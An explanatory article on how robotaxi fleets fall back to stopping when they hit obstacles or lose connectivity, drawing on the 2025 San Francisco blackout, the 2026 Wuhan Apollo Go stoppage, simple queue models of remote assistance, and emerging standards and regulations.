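Rerouting also requires a map, an accurate position and a turning before the obstacle. A car on a motorway that first detects the sofa from 60 metres away has no exit to take, so rerouting mainly helps cars farther back that have received a report. Sending every car in a fleet down the same detour can jam the detour too. If a side street can handle 300 vehicles an hour and already carries 200, diverting 150 robotaxis an hour onto it creates a queue that grows by 50 vehicles an hour.

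Remote assistance needs a radio link, an available operator and a camera view that shows the problem. The operator might confirm that a traffic light is out or suggest a path around a sofa in the road. The main danger comes from where the car waits for help. At the kerb it is a nuisance at most, but in the middle of a junction it blocks other traffic until an operator responds.

To pull over, a car needs working steering, a view of the space beside it and somewhere to stop. As with any fail-safe trajectory, it should observe that the space is free before moving there. Pulling over is risky if the car has to cross a busy lane, and it may be impossible on a bridge, in a tunnel or on an elevated road with no hard shoulder.

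Stopping in the lane is the right choice when the steering or the main sensors have failed, because the car can no longer reliably steer or detect what is around it. A stationary car does little harm on a quiet street. On a faster road, a driver who approaches at 80 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 75 metres to stop. If a lorry hides the stationary car until it is 40 metres away, that driver hits it at 73 km/h. In a junction, on a railway crossing or outside a fire station, a stationary car can do serious harm even if nobody hits it.

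### What is a minimal risk condition?

A vehicle that pulls over or stops in its lane reaches what SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) cites the standard's 2019 wording, which defines this as a condition to which a person or the automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not complete a trip. The 2021 edition specifies a "stable, stopped condition". The manoeuvre that gets the vehicle there is the minimal risk manoeuvre.

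Despite the name, the definition doesn't require the lowest possible risk. According to *Minimal risk condition* (2020) by BSI, the British standards body, its January 2020 definition described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, BSI had changed this to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Almost any stop is less risky than continuing to drive blind, so a car stopped in the fast lane could meet the definition.

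Stanford CIS (2022), the internet and society centre at Stanford's law school, separates two meanings that people often confuse. The attainable condition is the best stop the automated system can manage, given its own limitations and those of the vehicle and the road. The expected condition is the stop it should manage given the vehicle and the road alone. If a car has good brakes and steering and is beside an empty hard shoulder, but its software can't pull over without help, the attainable condition is a stop in the lane and the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. J3016 uses the attainable meaning, so weaker software has an easier standard to meet.

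Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has argued for four years that the definition should include a minimum standard. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* connects this argument to the levels of automation. A Level 4 system handles its own fallback within its operational design domain, whereas a Level 3 system relies on a person ready to take over. He thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane in a way a human driver would not.

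An international standard for the manoeuvre itself, ISO 23793-1, appeared in 2024. According to a summary by iTeh Standards (2024), it divides manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It sets rules for choosing between them, based on the state of the vehicle and the surrounding traffic, and for changing from one to the other. The standard doesn't cover how a car should detect that it needs to stop.

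### From one stopped car to a blocked street

A stop that is safe for one car can block the street for everybody else. Suppose a two-lane, one-way street carries 2,500 vehicles an hour, and a single lane can handle 1,800. If a robotaxi stops in one lane, the queue behind it grows by 700 vehicles an hour. At 7.5 metres of lane per vehicle, the queue fills both lanes back to a junction 200 metres away in under five minutes. An agent who answers within a minute prevents this, but after 20 minutes the queue is already blocking the crossing traffic. Some of that traffic may be other robotaxis, which then need help as well.

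The risk of a collision also grows with the number of stopped cars and the length of the stop. Suppose one passing driver in 10,000 fails to notice a stationary car and hits it, and 2,000 vehicles pass each stopped car every hour. A car that stops for five minutes has a 1.7 per cent chance of being hit. If 100 cars stop for an hour each, the expected number of collisions is 20. The true figure would probably be lower because traffic slows in a jam, but a developer who tested only a single five-minute stop would learn little about the risk when many cars stop for longer.

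Testing one car at a time also cannot show how often many cars will stop at once. If each of 1,000 cars independently has to stop in its lane once every 10,000 hours, and each stop lasts half an hour, the fleet averages one stop every ten hours and rarely has two at once. But a shared cause, such as a network failure, can stop a hundred cars in the same minute while barely changing the average stop rate per car.

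Two mass stoppages, in San Francisco and Wuhan, give some evidence of how fleets cope. Neither began with an object in the road, but an earthquake or flood could put obstacles in front of hundreds of cars and trigger the same fallbacks. Floodwater had a similar effect on a smaller scale in San Francisco in November 2026.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. According to Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, more than 130,000 customers lost power, and Waymo had over 800 cars in the Bay Area. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that this is right.

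Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog. Some answers were delayed, and this added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

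At 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling journalists that its service was running, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), which reproduces the mayor's texts to the company's chief executive. At 5:46 the mayor wrote that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves. At 8:24 the chief executive replied that her teams had cleared, before 7 p.m., every location the mayor had reported.

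City officials later questioned the company at a hearing. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, most cars pulled over and parked, but in 63 reported cases cars stopped in junctions to wait for human instructions. If each case was a failure to cross a dark signal, the cars still crossed successfully more than 99 per cent of the time. That would be a good result in a test of one car, but across the fleet it meant that robotaxis stopped in dozens of junctions.

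The cause of the delays is less clear than Waymo's account suggests. If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly over five hours and every one led to a request, each of the company's 70 or so agents would have received about 20 requests an hour. They could have kept up as long as each answer took less than three minutes. Waymo says its cars send requests only occasionally, so a backlog suggests that requests came in bursts, answers took much longer than usual, or something was wrong with the link.

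CBS News reports that mobile phone service failed and that cars lost contact with their base. Smith, writing soon after the blackout, also suggested this possibility. Smith added that the cars may have rejected the agents' recommendations, or that Waymo may have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning so many requests. These explanations could all be partly true. An agent can't clear a backlog quickly if half the cars have a poor connection and some of the others reject the agent's recommendations.

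### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m. (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). Some cars stopped on elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer who estimated that at least 100 cars were involved. The Wuhan fleet had more than 1,000 cars (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so perhaps a tenth of the fleet was affected.

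In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service didn't answer his calls. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the fast traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes lasted nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

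Police gave the preliminary cause as a "system failure", a term too broad to identify what failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication with the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with the cloud, which triggered the cars' "minimal risk strategy" and made them stop where they were. The commentary doesn't cite an official investigation, but its explanation fits the recorded message and the fact that so many cars stopped at once.

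If it is correct, the problem was the fallback's design, because the fallback worked as the engineers had intended. Losing contact with the cloud doesn't damage a car's brakes, steering or cameras. Zhu thinks the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. In Stanford's terms, the attainable condition was a stop in the lane, and the expected condition was a stop on the hard shoulder, at least where there was one.

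More agents would have shortened the backlog in San Francisco, at least for cars with a working link. They could not have moved any of the cars in Wuhan, because agents had no connection to them.

### A thousand cars and fifteen staff

In a simple queue model, a small increase in requests can stop most of a fleet. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 15 staff, who can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 900 an hour in total. A car stops whenever it sends a request and waits there for an answer.

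On a normal day, each moving car asks for help once every two hours. The fleet sends about 500 requests an hour, and only about eight cars are stationary at any time. Then the power fails, and each moving car starts to ask ten times an hour. At first the fleet sends requests at a rate of 10,000 an hour, so stopped cars pile up. Stopped cars don't send new requests, however, so the rate falls as more of them stop. The system settles when the moving cars send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer. With M cars moving,

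10M = 900, so M = 90.

The other 910 cars are stationary. Dividing 910 by the 900 answers given per hour gives an average stop of about 61 minutes. Each car drives for six minutes between stops.

| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 992 | 8 | 1 minute |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 450 | 550 | 37 minutes |
| 10 | 90 | 910 | 61 minutes |

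The staff can keep up with about 0.9 requests per car per hour. Above that rate, doubling the number of requests halves the number of moving cars.

The collapse is also fast. If all the cars are moving when the power fails, roughly 910 × (1 − e^(−10t)) of them will have stopped after t hours, which is 575 cars after six minutes and 835 after 15 minutes. Recovery takes much longer. If power returns and every car goes back to requesting help once every two hours, the staff need about an hour and a half to clear the backlog.

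In a real fleet, unlike this one, some cars wait at the kerb, where they do little harm, and agents under pressure may answer faster or make more mistakes. The model also leaves out the effect of stationary cars on each other, which makes the disruption worse. If the software handles the resulting jams poorly and each moving car requests help 20 times an hour instead of ten, only 45 cars keep moving.

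### More authority or more staff?

Waymo's main remedy was to let its cars make more decisions without remote help. It began updating the fleet with information about power cuts so that cars can cross more decisively at dead signals during an outage. If the software in the hypothetical fleet learned to handle nine out of ten of these cases alone, each car would request help once an hour instead of ten times, and 900 cars would keep moving instead of 90.

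The drawback is the mistakes that an agent would have caught. Those 900 cars make about 8,100 decisions an hour without help. If an agent would have corrected one in every 1,000, the fleet makes about eight extra mistakes an hour. This may be acceptable when a car is creeping through a junction with a clear view in all directions, but it would be much harder to accept when a car is deciding whether floodwater is shallow enough to drive through.

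The alternative is to hire more people. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. To answer all 10,000 requests an hour, the hypothetical fleet would need 167 staff instead of 15, and most would be idle on an ordinary day. Operators could share a reserve, but its staff would have to know several companies' systems, and a regional disaster might hit all the companies at once.

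Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same blackout. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service, and he blames regulators for requiring a connection. Cummings and Riggs are partly talking about different failures. Spare staff help when the link works but too many questions come in, while a car needs its own fallback when the link is dead. A fleet needs both, but the fallback seems more urgent, because without it a single network fault can stop every car that depends on the link.

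A fallback that works without a network has drawbacks too. The car needs a stored list of places to stop, and any of these may be full or closed when the car gets there. It also needs a rule for how long to wait for remote help. If it waits only ten seconds, it will sometimes park when an answer was about to arrive, but after ten minutes the queue behind it may have blocked the next junction. The limit should probably be much shorter for a car in a junction than for one beside the kerb.

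### Fewer cars in the wrong place

An operator can also limit the number of cars in an affected area. Without a limit, the hypothetical operator has 90 cars moving and 910 stuck in the blackout zone. If it let in only 90 cars, about 75 would be moving at any time, and the other 15 would each be stationary for little more than a minute. The limit would keep almost 900 stationary cars off the street, with about 15 fewer cars moving.

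Limiting the number of cars on the road may be the easiest remedy, but the operator has to act within minutes, since more than half the fleet is stuck after six minutes. It also needs somewhere to put the other cars. A limit also takes transport away from people when they may need it most. Jacobs reports that the San Francisco blackout also halted public transport in several neighbourhoods. If many people come to depend on robotaxis, withdrawing all the cars during an emergency could itself cause harm. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley say emergency plans should cover this mass dependence, along with lost communications and overwhelmed recovery crews.

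### Which car should move first?

Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. When this happens, staff who treat each car as a separate problem may waste much of their time.

Suppose five cars are stuck in a line on a narrow street, and only the front car has a clear road ahead. An agent who starts at the front can free all five with five answers. If the agent starts at the back instead, the first four answers go to cars that are still blocked, and only the fifth frees a car. The agent then has to start again with the remaining four, so clearing the line takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 answers. In a fleet already short of staff, tripling the work per car could cause the backlog that the agents are trying to clear.

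A fleet-level system would compare the cars' positions, find the one blocking the others, and move it to the top of the list. It could also weigh the harm each stop causes, so that a car in front of a fire engine comes before 20 cars in a car park. It would need up-to-date positions for the whole fleet and reports from people outside the company. According to CBS News, city officials had trouble reaching Waymo on the night of the blackout until the mayor called personally.

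Staff could also answer similar requests together. If 40 cars request help with the same dead traffic light or sofa, one agent could study the scene once and send the answer to all of them. This would save a great deal of time, but a wrong answer would affect all 40 cars. Each car would still have to check the advice against its own sensors, and a sensible operator would send one car through before releasing the others.

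### What regulators did next

After the blackout, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission looked into the incident. The Cyprus Mail article reports that the department was drafting rules to make remote drivers "meet high standards for safety, accountability and responsiveness". Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wanted regulators to also require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. The department's freeway ban of November 2026, which CBS News covered, concerned construction zones, not the blackout.

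China reacted more strongly to the events in Wuhan. By late April the authorities had suspended new robotaxi licences, stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets and called for a review, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported on 23 July that authorisations were in force again. Two weeks earlier, most of Apollo Go's Wuhan cars were still under covers in remote car parks, according to the Chinese commentary.

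China then issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The standard also sets requirements for when and how a car must carry out a minimal risk strategy. The draft submitted for approval in June addressed the apparent problem in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网, it required a system to use reasonable control strategies of its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that merely stops in a fast lane would presumably not meet that requirement, though much depends on how testers interpret "reasonable".

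Shanghai has added rules for operators of test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect on 30 October 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models. A company must send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. It must also have one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three with approval. At one officer for every three vehicles, the invented fleet of 1,000 cars would need 333 officers, twice as many as it takes to answer every request in the blackout. Waymo's ratio of one agent to about 43 cars is far lower, but a safety officer has to supervise the vehicle as well as help it.

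The 15-minute rule is easy to meet for one car but very hard for a hundred. If ten crews each take half an hour to reach and move a car, they need five hours to clear 100 cars. In Wuhan, traffic police did much of the work. Smith says that firefighters and police officers in American cities are in effect subsidising the companies.

### The United Nations regulation

A United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles in June 2026, but they were not yet in force in late November. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted on the same requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

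The version under the 1958 agreement will be Regulation No. 185. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the 62 parties six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. It would then enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The new rules replace the term "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate because the state reduces risk without necessarily minimising it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, explains that the rules specify when a car must reach this condition but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Examples of acceptable end states range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space.

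This flexibility is deliberate. The regulation relies more on a company's safety management, its written safety case and the monitoring of its cars in use than on tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The approach is defensible because the best place to stop differs between a country lane and a tunnel, and a fixed rule might force a damaged car to move when it shouldn't.

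Regulators can use monitoring to correct bad stops only if companies report them. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out that the draft would require a manufacturer to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, which the draft didn't define (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). A hundred cars that stopped as designed on an elevated ring road might therefore not count as failures. A regulator would still hear about them from the police and the newspapers, but it would have no comparable record of smaller stoppages that might have given a warning.

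*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that seven parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, asked in November for permission to prepare amendments to the rules. They hope to have intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. A United Nations rule on how a whole fleet should stop is therefore unlikely before 2028, and city and national authorities will have to set their own until then.
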